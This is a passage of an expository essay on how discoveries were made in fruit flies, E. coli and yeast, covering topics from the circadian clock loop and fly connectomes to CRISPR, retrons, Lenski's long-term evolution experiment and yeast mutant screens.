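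The next advance came once researchers had good antibodies for staining PER. In 1988 Hall and Rosbash's laboratories reported that the amount of PER in fly neurons rises and falls every 24 hours, peaking at night. In 1990 they reported that the messenger RNA for PER also cycles, peaking several hours before the protein. The RNA did not cycle in mutants without working PER, but supplying normal PER restored the cycle. The researchers concluded that PER reduces the activity of its own gene.

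By the late 1990s, biologists had identified most of the main parts of the loop. Two proteins, CLOCK and CYCLE, switch on *period* and *timeless*. The cell makes the PER protein from *period*, but an enzyme called DOUBLETIME marks it for destruction, so it builds up slowly. The TIM protein, from *timeless*, binds to PER and protects it. Together they enter the nucleus and block CLOCK and CYCLE, which turns off *period* and *timeless*. In the morning, light causes the cell to destroy TIM. PER then breaks down too, and the genes can switch on again. Without the delays, the loop would run much faster than once a day.

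Mammals have three versions of *period* and use a similar loop. Fly researchers also learned from the mouse, where Joseph Takahashi's group found *Clock* before anyone found it in the fly. Mutations in clock genes cause some rare inherited sleep disorders in humans. Plants, however, have a comparable loop built largely from unrelated proteins, and cyanobacteria have a clock that keeps time without switching genes on and off. Hall, Rosbash and Young received the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, 46 years after the first mutants.

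### The limits of single-gene mutants

Benzer's group also trained flies to avoid a smell by pairing it with an electric shock, and looked for mutant strains that failed to learn or quickly forgot. One such mutant, *dunce*, reported in 1976, lacks a working version of an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a small molecule that carries signals inside cells. Another, *rutabaga*, has a defect in an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP.

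These findings mattered for the study of memory, but cyclic AMP has many functions in many kinds of cell. Yoshihara and Ito (2012), in *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity*, recall the frustration that studies of behavioural mutants kept leading to general cell biology, such as signalling or membrane recycling, and revealed little about how networks of neurons control behaviour. A complex behaviour depends on particular neurons, but a typical mutation affects a gene in every cell that uses it.

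A 2017 essay, *Open questions*, goes further and concludes that Hirsch was largely right. It argues that informative mutants are rare because there are many uninteresting ways to disrupt a behaviour, and that most of the well-understood cases involve genes with narrow roles in the sense organs. That seems fair for complex behaviour in general. But Benzer only needed some single genes to give access to a mechanism, as *period* did, even if not every behaviour depended on one gene.

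### Switching chosen cells on and off

To study circuits, researchers needed to change particular neurons and leave the rest alone. In 1993 Andrea Brand and Norbert Perrimon published a way to do this with a protein and a stretch of DNA from yeast, neither of which flies normally have. The protein, Gal4, switches on genes, and the DNA, called UAS, is where it attaches.

Researchers use two fly lines to switch on a chosen gene only in certain cells. In the first line, they insert the gene for Gal4 close to fly DNA that is active only in those cells, so only those cells make Gal4. The second line carries the chosen gene next to the UAS, but the gene stays mostly silent because this line has no Gal4. When the two lines mate, their offspring inherit both pieces, and the chosen gene switches on only in the cells that make Gal4.

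Any line of the first kind can mate with any line of the second, so a thousand of each would allow experiments with a million combinations from 2,000 stocks. A laboratory that makes a new line of either kind therefore makes every existing line of the other kind more useful.

Researchers first used the system to shut neurons down permanently, for example with part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from passing signals on. But a nervous system may compensate for neurons that never work. In 2001 Toshihiro Kitamoto added a temperature switch, a mutant version of a gene called *shibire*. Neurons with the mutant protein work normally at lower temperatures and stop transmitting at about 30°C. That year, other groups used the switch on the mushroom bodies, paired structures in the fly's brain, and found that flies needed signals from these neurons to recall a smell but not to learn it.

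Activating chosen neurons was harder. In 2005 Susana Lima and Gero Miesenböck put a channel from a mammal into the neurons that trigger a fly's escape. The channel opens when it binds ATP, so they injected flies with an inactive form of ATP that a flash of light would activate. After the flash, the flies jumped and beat their wings. Channelrhodopsin, a channel that opens in blue light, soon made the injection unnecessary. It worked well in larvae but less well in adults, because their brown cuticle blocks much of the light. Many fly researchers therefore turned to channels that open when warmed.

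In 2011 two groups used these tools to identify a small cluster of neurons in the male brain, called P1, that can set off courtship. Yoshihara and Ito think that clusters like this probably correspond to the courtship regions that Hotta and Benzer had mapped 35 years earlier. Yoshihara and Ito also activated different groups of cells and filmed the flies to find neurons that trigger other behaviours. In one strain, they found that a single pair of neurons triggers a complete feeding sequence, from extending the mouthparts to withdrawing them.

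The same system can turn off a gene instead of a neuron. In RNA interference, a cell that contains double-stranded RNA destroys messenger RNA with a matching sequence. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry*, describe genome-wide libraries of fly lines, each of which can make double-stranded RNA against one gene, usually under the control of a UAS. A biologist can therefore disable a gene in adult muscle or a few neurons even if the embryo could not survive without it. RNA interference often leaves some of the gene's activity in place and sometimes affects the wrong gene, so researchers usually check an interesting result by another method.

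### The wiring map

Even with these tools, researchers usually had to guess which neurons to test, because they did not know how most neurons were connected. A connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them, removes much of the guesswork. *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020) describes a partial map with more than 25,000 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first map of a whole adult fly brain, from one female. It covers 139,255 neurons, about a seventh of Benzer's guess, and 54.5 million synapses between them.

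The work began with electron microscope images of thousands of thin slices of the brain, which another group had already made public. Software aligned the images, and neural networks traced each neuron from one slice to the next and detected the synapses. The tracing software sometimes cut a neuron in two or joined two neurons, so people had to check the results. At first, fly laboratories around the world corrected the neurons that interested them. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge later corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers.

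Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which is equivalent to a spinal cord. Imaging took seven microscopes 13 months, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. The map has 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Berg and colleagues compared it with maps of female brains and found 262 types of neuron only in the male, 69 only in the female, and 114 that differ in shape between the sexes. Most of these are deep in the brain, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same in both sexes. Males and females therefore seem to behave differently mainly because their brains route similar information differently.

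The maps include nearly every neuron, but fewer than half of the detected connections have an identified neuron at both ends. The share is 40.1% in the male map and 42% in the female map (54.5 million of about 130 million synapses). Most of the missing ends are on the receiving side, where the branches are thinnest. Strongly connected neurons usually share many synapses, so the maps probably miss few strong connections even though they leave most individual synapses incomplete.

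Individual flies also differ. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2023) compared two brains and found that cell types and strong connections were largely stable, but the number of synapses in a given connection was surprisingly variable. The most common type of neuron in the mushroom bodies was almost twice as numerous in one brain as in the other. A map of one fly's brain is therefore a better guide to which neurons are connected than to how many synapses connect them.

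Researchers have started to test predictions from the maps. In *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (2026), Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues searched the male map for neurons that connect directly to the output fibres of the 1,314 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the nerve cord. They found eight that connect this way to the giant fibres, which trigger escape. When they activated these eight with light, the giant fibres became easier to excite, as expected from the map.

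In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring to simulate almost every neuron in the female brain as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons also activated the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on living flies confirmed several of the model's predictions about other neurons. This is impressive for a model that gives every neuron the same basic electrical properties, but feeding involves a fairly short route from taste to muscle. The model may do worse on behaviour that depends on memory, mood or precise timing. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a realistic simulated fly body that can walk and fly. They controlled it with artificial neural networks trained to imitate real flies, not with the connectome.

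*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, compares neuroscience without a wiring diagram to reverse-engineering a microprocessor without one. A diagram may be necessary, but the fly maps do not show how strong each synapse is, how it changes with experience, or which hormones are circulating. They include chemical synapses but not the direct electrical connections between neurons. Nobody could have discovered the clock's feedback loop from a connectome, because the loop runs inside single cells.

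### New tools or new questions

If discoveries in the fly depended only on new tools, each should have followed soon after the tools it needed. Several did not.

| Finding | Main tools | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants that ignore light (1967) | A mutagen, tubes and a lamp | Mostly the question |
| Clock mutants (1971) | A mutagen, standard crosses, hourly counts of flies | Mostly the question |
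| Body regions that control courtship (1976) | Mosaic flies and surface markers | Mostly the question |
| The clock's feedback loop (1984–1998) | Gene cloning, antibodies | The tools |
| Neurons that trigger courtship or feeding (2011–2012) | GAL4/UAS, heat-activated channels | The tools |
| The brain's wiring (2024) | Electron microscopy, AI tracing | The tools |

Morgan could not have made the first two findings with his flies in 1910, because he had no way to make mutants in quantity. Muller's X-rays would have made them possible from 1927. Konopka used a chemical to make his mutants, and he used automatic recorders, but for his first test he only had to notice whether males emerged by day or by night. Some mutants already existed in Caltech's collection of old stocks, where Benzer found flies that did not respond to light. Geneticists had kept these stocks for other reasons.

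So geneticists could probably have found clock mutants up to 40 years earlier, although they might not have known what to do with them. Biologists such as Colin Pittendrigh did not work out in detail how the fly's daily rhythm responds to light and temperature until the 1950s and 1960s. Even then, some scientists regarded biological rhythms as close to the occult, according to a recollection in *Time measurement in insect photoperiodism*. Checking 2,000 stocks made sense to Benzer and Konopka only because they believed a single gene could affect the rhythm.

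Explaining the mutants took new methods as well as a new question. Konopka knew in 1972 what he wanted to find out about *period*, as did many others, but they made little progress on its mechanism until they could clone the gene.

Some of the tools also came out of earlier research on flies. Kitamoto's temperature switch for controlling neurons depended on the *shibire* mutant, which David Suzuki's group had reported in 1973 after searching for flies that heat paralysed. Kazuo Ikeda, who had hoped to find the neurons that command flight, studied the mutant and found that its nerve endings could not recycle the tiny sacs that release chemical signals. Kitamoto was working in the laboratory next to Ikeda's when he made the switch.

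## E. coli: major discoveries made after the basics were known

By about 1970 biologists could explain in outline how *E. coli* uses its genes and copies them. They knew the genetic code, which matches each group of three DNA letters (a codon) to an amino acid, the building block of proteins, or to a stop signal. François Jacob and Jacques Monod had shown that a cell can switch a row of neighbouring genes, called an operon, on or off together. Biologists also knew that the two strands of DNA separate during copying and each serves as the template for a new strand.

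That outline has held up. *The EcoCyc Database in 2021* (Keseler, Gama-Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts recently revised some of the definitions in Jacob and Monod's 60-year-old model, but the model itself survived. Biologists who stayed with the bacterium, or came back to it, went on to find an immune system that remembers past infections and a whole class of genes that earlier searches had skipped. Stent might still have been unimpressed, since none of the later discoveries needed new laws of physics.

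Even the well-studied parts of E. coli's chemistry were not fully understood. Decades ago, geneticists identified the genes for making ubiquinol-8, a greasy molecule that carries electrons in the cell's membrane, but Keseler and colleagues could find no published test-tube assays for most of the enzymes, perhaps because failed experiments are hard to publish. In 2019 another group discovered that most of these enzymes work together in one cluster, which shields the greasy part of the molecule from water. Purifying the enzymes one at a time would have broken up the cluster.

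### CRISPR

In the mid-1980s Yoshizumi Ishino, a new postdoctoral researcher at Osaka University, was sequencing an *E. coli* gene called *iap*, which affects an enzyme that removes phosphate. Just past the end of the gene he found a sequence of 29 DNA letters that occurred five times, with a different 32-letter stretch between consecutive copies. At first he thought it was a mistake, according to Asian Scientist's *On The Cusp Of CRISPR* (2020).

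The repeats were also hard to sequence. Each is partly a palindrome, so the DNA folded back on itself and stopped the sequencing reaction. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, recall that sequencing the region took several months, where it would now take a day. Nothing in the databases matched the sequence. Ishino's group described the repeats in the discussion of their 1987 paper on *iap* without suggesting a function, and Ishino moved to Yale to work on something else.

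The explanation came from other microbes. In 1992 Francisco Mojica, in Spain, noticed similar repeats in a salt-loving archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles bacteria but is only distantly related to them. He made the repeats a focus of his research, not a popular decision according to Scientific American's *5 Big Mysteries about CRISPR's Origins*. He first suspected that they helped the microbe adjust its genes to salt, and then that they helped share out DNA when a cell divides. Other biologists found a set of genes, named *cas*, that often lie beside the repeats. Many of the first archaeal genomes came from heat-loving species, so one group of researchers proposed that the *cas* genes repaired DNA damaged by heat.

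All of these ideas were wrong. The stretches between the repeats, called spacers, held the clue. By 2005 the databases held enough viral DNA for three groups to notice independently that some spacers matched DNA from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) or plasmids (small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria). Two of the groups pointed out that these phages did not infect the strains with the matching spacers. Some of the biologists who had proposed DNA repair changed their minds, and Makarova, Grishin and colleagues worked out how the *cas* genes might defend a cell against phages in *A putative RNA-interference-based immune system in prokaryotes* (2006).

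In 2007 researchers tested the idea in *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yoghurt. Adding a spacer that matched a phage made the bacteria resistant to that phage, and deleting the matching sequence from the phage allowed it to infect them again.

Biologists now know that two Cas proteins capture a piece of the invader's DNA and insert it as a new spacer, usually at one end of the row, so the spacers form a rough record of past infections. The cell copies the row into RNA and cuts this into short guides with one spacer each. Other Cas proteins carry a guide and destroy any DNA they meet that matches it. They normally don't destroy the cell's own spacers because they also need a short sequence next to the target, typically AAG in *E. coli*, and the repeats beside the spacers lack it.

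*E. coli* destroys the DNA with a complex of several proteins and a separate cutting enzyme. *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes throat infections, needs only one protein, Cas9, which made it a much more convenient tool. A biologist can make an RNA that matches part of almost any gene, and Cas9 will cut the gene where the RNA matches. Animal cells often make small errors when they repair the cut, which disables the gene. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna received the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, 33 years after Ishino's paper.

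It would have been difficult for biologists to find all this by studying *E. coli* alone. In 1987 they had too few viral sequences to compare with the spacers, and the system is inactive in an ordinary *E. coli* culture. A protein called H-NS keeps the *cas* genes switched off in K-12, the strain that Crick had wanted most laboratories to use, so a geneticist who deleted the genes would probably have seen no difference. Nobody knows what normally lifts this block. Researchers can force the system on by removing H-NS, but it then protects cells at 30°C and not at 37°C, the usual laboratory temperature, according to *CRISPR-Cas adaptation in Escherichia coli* (Mitić, Bolt and Ivančić-Baće, 2023).

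Sequences from wild bacteria suggest that the system targets prophages, which are phages lying dormant in a bacterium's chromosome. *Escherichia coli CRISPR arrays from early life fecal samples preferentially target prophages* (Dion, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports 946 distinct spacers sequenced from 1,048 *E. coli* isolates from the stools of Danish infants. Few spacers matched known free-living phages, but about half matched DNA in bacterial genomes, nearly always a prophage. A bacterium rarely had both a spacer and the prophage it matched, as expected if the system works in the gut. The evidence is indirect because Dion and colleagues inferred this activity from sequences rather than observing bacteria fight off a phage.

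### Retrons

Biologists waited even longer for an explanation of retrons. In 1984 researchers used gels to sort DNA and RNA from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* by size and saw unexplained bands. The bands were short pieces of single-stranded DNA, all the same length. Five years later biologists traced this DNA to a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They knew of these enzymes in viruses such as HIV but had never found one in a bacterium. Biologists also found retrons in *E. coli* strains.

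A retron can be conspicuous, filling a cell with hundreds of copies of its DNA. Yet *An experimental census of retrons for DNA production and genome editing* reports that biologists found 16 natural retrons over the next thirty years but had no conclusive evidence of what any of them did.

In 2020 Adi Millman and colleagues, in Rotem Sorek's group at the Weizmann Institute, showed that retrons defend bacteria against phages. One *E. coli* retron, Ec48, guards RecBCD, an enzyme complex that chops up foreign DNA. Many phages make proteins that disable RecBCD. When this happens, the retron releases a toxic protein that kills the cell, usually before the phage has finished multiplying. *The Battle between Bacteria and Bacteriophages* describes this as a second line of defence that acts when the first fails.

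The infected cell gains nothing by dying, as *The ecological consequences and evolution of retron-mediated suicide* points out, so the benefit has to go to nearby cells, which are often close relatives. A laboratory culture without phages would show no sign of this defense. A biologist could have tested for it in 1990 simply by adding phages to bacteria with and without a retron. But nobody had a strong reason to try, and a retron protects only against some phages, so a test with the wrong ones would have shown no effect.

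Sorek's group had reason to study retrons because some lie in "defence islands", where bacterial defence genes tend to cluster. In 2018 the group had searched tens of thousands of microbial genomes for gene families that are unusually common near known defences. They put candidates from many species into *E. coli* or another laboratory bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and exposed the cells to phages. They found nine new defences against phages and one against plasmids. One of the nine includes a piece of protein also found in the Toll receptors of flies and mammals. In 2020 Feng Zhang's group in Massachusetts reported 29 more sets of defence genes, some of them retrons, after similar tests in *E. coli*.

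Searching defence islands is efficient, but it favours defences near ones biologists already know and will not explain retrons found elsewhere. *Engineering bacteriophages for enhanced host range and efficacy* notes that some retrons lie nowhere near a defence island and may have other jobs, such as responding to stress.

Researchers now study how individual retrons work. One type destroys a molecule the cell needs for its chemistry, and Ec48 damages the cell's membrane. *Structural basis of the RNA-mediated Retron-Eco2 oligomerization* (2025) shows that the units of another *E. coli* retron join into a larger assembly with the help of their RNA. *New retron systems from environmental bacteria identify triggers of anti-phage defense* (2025) describes retrons from bacteria outside the usual laboratory strains and identifies what triggers them. About 11% of bacterial genomes contain a retron,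 and how most retrons work is still poorly understood.

### Genes too short to notice

In the same year that Masayori Inouye's group discovered the first retron, it also described MicF, a small RNA in *E. coli* that the cell does not translate into protein. MicF binds to the messenger RNA for a protein that forms pores in the cell's outer membrane, and stops the cell from making that protein.

By the end of the 1990s, biologists knew of only about a dozen small RNAs in *E. coli*, and had found many of them by accident. Genetic screens often missed them because random mutations rarely hit such short genes. The complete genome sequence of 1997 did not help much at first because gene-finding software looked for the start and stop signals of proteins, which these genes do not have.

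In 2001 three groups searched the supposedly empty stretches between *E. coli*'s genes by comparing them with those of relatives such as *Salmonella*. DNA that has no function changes quickly over evolutionary time, so a stretch that is nearly the same in both species probably has a function. The groups then checked whether the cell made RNA from these stretches. Together they confirmed more new small RNAs that year than biologists had found in the previous three decades.

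One of the new RNAs, RyhB, explained a long-standing puzzle about Fur, an *E. coli* protein that switches genes off when iron is plentiful but also seemed to switch some on. Fur switches off the gene for RyhB, which causes the cell to destroy the messenger RNAs for several proteins that contain iron. When iron runs short, Fur stops blocking RyhB, and the cell stops using iron in proteins it can do without. Once iron is plentiful again, RyhB disappears and those proteins return, which is why Fur seemed to switch their genes on.

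The genes for small proteins do have start and stop signals, but gene-finding software discarded most of them because they were short. Three of the 64 codons are stop signals, so in random DNA the chance of reading *n* codons without meeting a stop would be (61/64)^*n*. That is 38% for 20 codons, 9% for 50 and less than one in a million for 300. A run of 300 codons is therefore almost certainly a gene, while a run of 20 is usually there by chance. Discarding short runs was sensible because the genome contains tens of thousands of them, and keeping them all would have added far more false genes than real ones.

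Biologists needed other evidence to find the real ones. In 2008 Gisela Storz's group at the US National Institutes of Health and its collaborators looked for short sequences that related species shared and that began with a site where ribosomes, the machines that make proteins, bind well. They confirmed 18 new proteins of 50 amino acids or fewer. A later method, which doesn't depend on other species, uses an antibiotic that traps ribosomes just as they start making a protein, so researchers can find where in the genetic sequence each protein starts. In 2019 Storz's group and another group attached tags to 41 short candidates found this way and detected 38 of them in cells.

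Most of these proteins have no known function, and detecting a protein does not show that it does anything. But a few clearly matter. For example, the 49-amino-acid protein AcrZ attaches to a pump that expels antibiotics, and cells without AcrZ are more sensitive to some of these drugs.

### Finding the middle of the cell

*E. coli* is rod-shaped and divides very close to its midpoint. In 1967 researchers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, described a mutant that often divided near one end, pinching off a tiny sphere with no chromosome. In 1989 Piet de Boer, Robin Crossley and Lawrence Rothfield showed that three genes, *minC*, *minD* and *minE*, determine where the cell divides. The MinC protein blocks division, MinD helps it do so, and MinE somehow keeps them from blocking division at the middle of the cell.

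In 1999, de Boer and David Raskin attached green fluorescent protein, which glows in living cells, to MinD and saw it move in a way nobody had predicted. MinD gathered at one end of the cell, left, gathered at the other end and came back, about once a minute. The natural guess had been that the proteins stayed in place, with the blockers at the ends and MinE in the middle. An experiment by the same two researchers in 1997 had seemed to confirm part of this, because MinE tagged with the fluorescent protein appeared as a ring near the midpoint.

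The movement depends on ATP, a small molecule that MinD uses as fuel. With ATP attached, MinD sticks to the membrane and attracts more MinD, along with MinC. MinE then binds to MinD and makes it break down its ATP, so it falls off. MinD drifts through the cell until it picks up new ATP and can stick again. It tends to settle at the far end, where there is less MinE to knock it off, and the process then repeats in the other direction. MinC travels with MinD and spends the least time around the middle of the cell, so the cell builds its dividing ring there.

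Geneticists knew the genes and roughly what they did for ten years without suspecting that the proteins oscillated. Older methods of locating a protein usually required killing the cells first, so a microscopist would have seen MinD at the left end of some cells and the right end of others, and could easily have taken this for random variation. In 2008 a German group mixed purified MinD and MinE with ATP on a flat artificial membrane, and the proteins formed travelling waves, which showed that the pattern needs very little else from the cell. *Bacillus subtilis*, by contrast, has relatives of MinC and MinD but no MinE, and it uses other proteins to keep them near its ends without oscillation.

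### Twelve flasks and a freezer

Richard Lenski wanted to know whether evolution would take the same course if it ran again. In 1988 he started twelve populations from a single strain of *E. coli*, each in its own flask of the same sugar solution. Every day, researchers move 0.1 mL from each flask into 9.9 mL of fresh solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations, or roughly 75 days, the laboratory freezes samples that it can later revive.

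Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that the original plan was to stop the experiment after 2,000 generations. At the time, nobody had sequenced the genome of a free-living organism. From early growth data, his group estimated that between three and four beneficial mutations had spread through each population over those 2,000 generations. When they later sequenced the frozen bacteria, they found an average of about 7.5 mutations of all kinds. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by the time it returned from Texas to Michigan, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

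The liquid also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. *E. coli* normally cannot eat citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this to tell it apart from other species. Lenski once tried leaving the citrate out to simplify the liquid, but the cells then failed to grow on some days. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one flask turned cloudy because some of its bacteria had begun to eat the citrate. None of the other eleven populations had done the same by 75,000 generations.

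This could have been luck. The laboratory had failed to get a single citrate-eating mutant from the original strain, and put the rate of such mutations below 3.6 per 10 trillion cell divisions. Each flask produces about 500 million new cells a day, or about 2.3 trillion in 31,000 generations. Even at that limit, the expected number of such mutants is less than one per flask, so success in only one of twelve flasks did not require any special history. Alternatively, earlier mutations in that flask might have made the change easier.

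Frozen samples let researchers test these explanations. If only luck mattered, bacteria from any stage should be equally likely to evolve the ability when restarted. Zachary Blount and others in Lenski's laboratory restarted evolution from 270 samples taken at different times. Seventeen new citrate-eaters evolved, all descended from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then sequenced 29 bacteria from the population's history. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings in citrate, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. In the citrate-eaters, an accidental duplication had placed a second copy of a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA next to the original. This put a second copy of the gene behind a promoter (a switch that starts the copying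 of a gene into RNA) that works when oxygen is present.

To test this, the researchers added the new switch to a late bacterium that could not eat citrate. It could then grow on citrate, but it took more than 60 hours to start after the sugar ran out, and the flasks get fresh sugar every 24 hours. Extra copies of the switch and gene together made growth much faster, and the evolving bacteria had also gained extra copies before they took over the flask. When the researchers put many copies into the original 1988 strain, it grew on citrate, but poorly. So the earlier mutations had helped the bacteria use the new ability.

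Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much history mattered. Biologists can get citrate-eating *E. coli* much faster if they select for them directly, for example by leaving the cells for a long time with little else to eat. This is a good reason not to treat the change as extraordinarily difficult for the species, but it does not explain why late samples did better than early ones in the same conditions. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that the population had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition subsided.

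Lenski's experiment differs from the other cases because the bacteria changed while people studied them. The silent gene was there in 1988, and a biologist could have found it and switched it on. But the mutations that helped had not yet occurred, so no one could have found them or the order in which they arose. Some of the experiment's discoveries are therefore evidence about what a changing population can produce, not about how much remains to be found in an unchanging one.

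The frozen samples stay the same, and researchers keep using them and the old measurements to study new questions. An earlier analysis found that the bacteria were still getting better at growing in their flasks after 50,000 generations, with no sign of an upper limit. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026) uses the same data to examine whether this finding depends on how fitness is measured.

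Replays have not always explained the original result. In the flask where some bacteria evolved to eat citrate, others that did not eat it survived for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) investigated why in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*. The laboratory restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier dates, and the extinction never happened again. Lenski suspects that a change in the water, or perhaps soap left in a flask, caused the original extinction.

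## Yeast: from mutant hunts to a deletion of every gene

Baker's yeast grows almost as easily as *E. coli*, but its cells are organized much more like ours, with DNA in a nucleus and other compartments enclosed by membranes. It can live with one copy of each chromosome, which makes mutations easy to spot, or with two, which lets geneticists cross mutants to sort them by gene.

Until the 1990s, yeast geneticists mostly hunted for mutants defective in one process at a time. Three of these hunts led to Nobel Prizes. Once biologists had the genome sequence, they could delete each gene in turn and test nearly all the deletions in one experiment.

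### Cells that stop partway through division

Leland Hartwell wanted to know how cells control their division, but in the 1960s he could not do the genetics in human cells. He later said of yeast and human cells, "We had no confidence that the two would be so similar" (Fred Hutch, *From toothpicks and yeast to 'how we think about life'*, 2001).

Hartwell collected temperature-sensitive mutants, as Brenner's group had done in bacteria. His yeast mutants grew at 23°C but not at 36°C. Hartwell, in *Leland Hartwell*, traces the approach to his earlier contact with work on bacterial viruses. Most such mutants stop growing for reasons that have little to do with cell division, so he needed a way to recognise the few with defects in division itself.

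Yeast divides by growing a bud, which enlarges until it separates, so the bud's size shows how far a cell has got through division. In late 1968 Hartwell and his student Brian Reid were taking time-lapse photographs of mutants for another project when they realised that they could use bud size to identify mutations that block one particular step of division. Such a mutation should make all the cells stop with similar buds, whatever stage they had reached when the temperature rose, whereas a mutation that causes some general failure should make them stop with buds of every size.

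By 1973 Hartwell's group had 148 of these mutants, in 32 genes. Genome Biology (2001) credits him with more than 100 genes in all. Some of the genes encode machinery, such as an enzyme that copies DNA. One, *CDC28*, acts at the point where a cell commits itself to dividing. According to *The Dawn of Aurora Kinase Research*, it encodes the first cyclin-dependent kinase identified, one of a family of enzymes that drive division by attaching phosphate to other proteins.

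Paul Nurse, whom Hartwell's work had inspired, found the same enzyme in fission yeast, a distant relative. In 1987 his group showed that the human version of the gene could keep a fission yeast mutant dividing. It had taken almost twenty years to learn how right Hartwell had been to choose yeast. He and Nurse shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Tim Hunt, who had discovered the enzyme's partner proteins in sea urchins.

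### Cells that grow dense

In the late 1970s Peter Novick and Randy Schekman, at Berkeley, wanted to know how cells export proteins. Microscopists had already shown that proteins in pancreas cells enter a network of internal membranes, pass through further compartments, and reach the surface in small sacs called vesicles. But hardly anyone knew which genes controlled the process.

Novick and Schekman found their first mutant, *sec1*, by testing temperature-sensitive strains for a failure to release enzymes. At the higher temperature, its cells filled with vesicles and became denser. A yeast cell uses membrane from these vesicles to enlarge its surface, so a blocked cell keeps making protein but can't expand to hold it.

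This gave them a much faster way to search. They treated cells with a mutagen, warmed them, spun them in a liquid that was denser towards the bottom, and individually tested only the densest cells. In 1980 they reported mutants in 23 genes, spread unevenly enough among them to suggest that there were more genes to find.

They then put the genes in order by combining mutations. Suppose one mutation makes proteins pile up in the internal network and another makes them pile up in vesicles. If a cell with both has a swollen network and few vesicles, the gene with the first mutation must act earlier. Meanwhile, James Rothman was purifying the proteins that move vesicles in mammalian cells, and in 1989 one of them was found to match the yeast gene *SEC18*. Schekman and Rothman shared the 2013 Nobel Prize with Thomas Südhof.

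### Starved cells under a microscope

Cells can also wrap parts of themselves in membrane and digest them, a process called autophagy. Microscopists had seen it in mammalian cells by the early 1960s, but three decades later nobody had identified the genes involved.

Yoshinori Ohsumi, who set up his own laboratory in Tokyo in 1988, studied the vacuole, the compartment where yeast breaks down its waste. A normal vacuole digests whatever enters it too fast for anyone to see. Ohsumi took mutants that lacked the vacuole's digestive enzymes and starved them of nitrogen, which should have forced them to consume themselves. Within hours their vacuoles filled with small round bodies, which he could see moving under an ordinary light microscope.

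Ohsumi and Miki Tsukada then mutated these cells and looked for any whose vacuoles stayed empty during starvation. The first mutant they found also died early when starved, so they used early death to narrow down the candidates before checking their vacuoles. In 1993 they reported mutants in 15 genes. Many of these genes have human counterparts. Ohsumi received the 2016 Nobel Prize.

The hunt needed no new equipment. Light microscopes were centuries old, and yeast geneticists already had mutants without the digestive enzymes in the 1970s, so someone could probably have done it at least ten years earlier. But few biologists thought the vacuole was interesting, and laboratories normally feed their yeast well. A well-fed cell can live without autophagy, and a starved one shows nothing unusual if its digestive enzymes work, so someone had to starve a mutant without those enzymes to see the process.

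### Thousands of genes that nobody had noticed

In 1996 an international group published the complete yeast genome, the first for any organism whose cells have a nucleus. Oliver (2022), in *From Petri Plates to Petri Nets, a revolution in yeast biology*, compares its roughly 6,200 probable genes with the 769 positions that geneticists had mapped, over about forty years, by the time sequencing began. Biologists could suggest a function for only about 40% of the genes, even when they counted a resemblance to known genes in other species.

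Oliver recalls that before the sequencing, some people said the map was saturated for functions such as DNA repair. As in the Heidelberg screen, that could be true only of genes the screens could detect. They usually missed genes that mattered only in untested conditions, as well as duplicated genes, which are common in yeast partly because an ancestor's whole genome doubled. The new list also left out most genes for proteins shorter than 100 amino acids, much like the early *E. coli* lists.

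Geneticists now had thousands of genes with no known defect, so they had to work in reverse, deleting a gene and then looking for what went wrong. One European project deleted a gene known only as YDL120 and found that the cells could not grow on glycerol, which yeast can use only if its mitochondria (the compartments that release energy from food) are working. Another laboratory traced the fault to the way mitochondria handle iron. The gene resembled the human gene behind Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited disease of the nervous system, and the human version corrected the defect in the yeast. Oliver calls this a rare case, and the project explained fewer genes than its members had hoped.

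### A strain for every gene

Several laboratories decided to delete every gene in the same strain. Giaever and Nislow (2014) recount in *The Yeast Deletion Collection* that the cost exceeded the US National Institutes of Health's grant limit of $500,000 a year, so Mark Johnston and Ronald Davis split the work. Johnston got $1.26 million to make the strains and Davis $1.05 million to make the DNA for them. Sixteen laboratories carried out the project between 1998 and 2002.

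For each gene, researchers made a piece of DNA with a drug-resistance gene in the middle and, at each end, a short sequence that matched the DNA on one side of the target. Yeast readily swaps such a piece into its chromosome in place of the target gene, and the drug kills any cell that has not made the swap. Because the researchers did not know which genes a cell could live without, they began with cells that had two copies of each gene and deleted only one. These cells then produced one-copy spores, half of them with the deletion. If the spores with the deletion never grew, the gene was essential.

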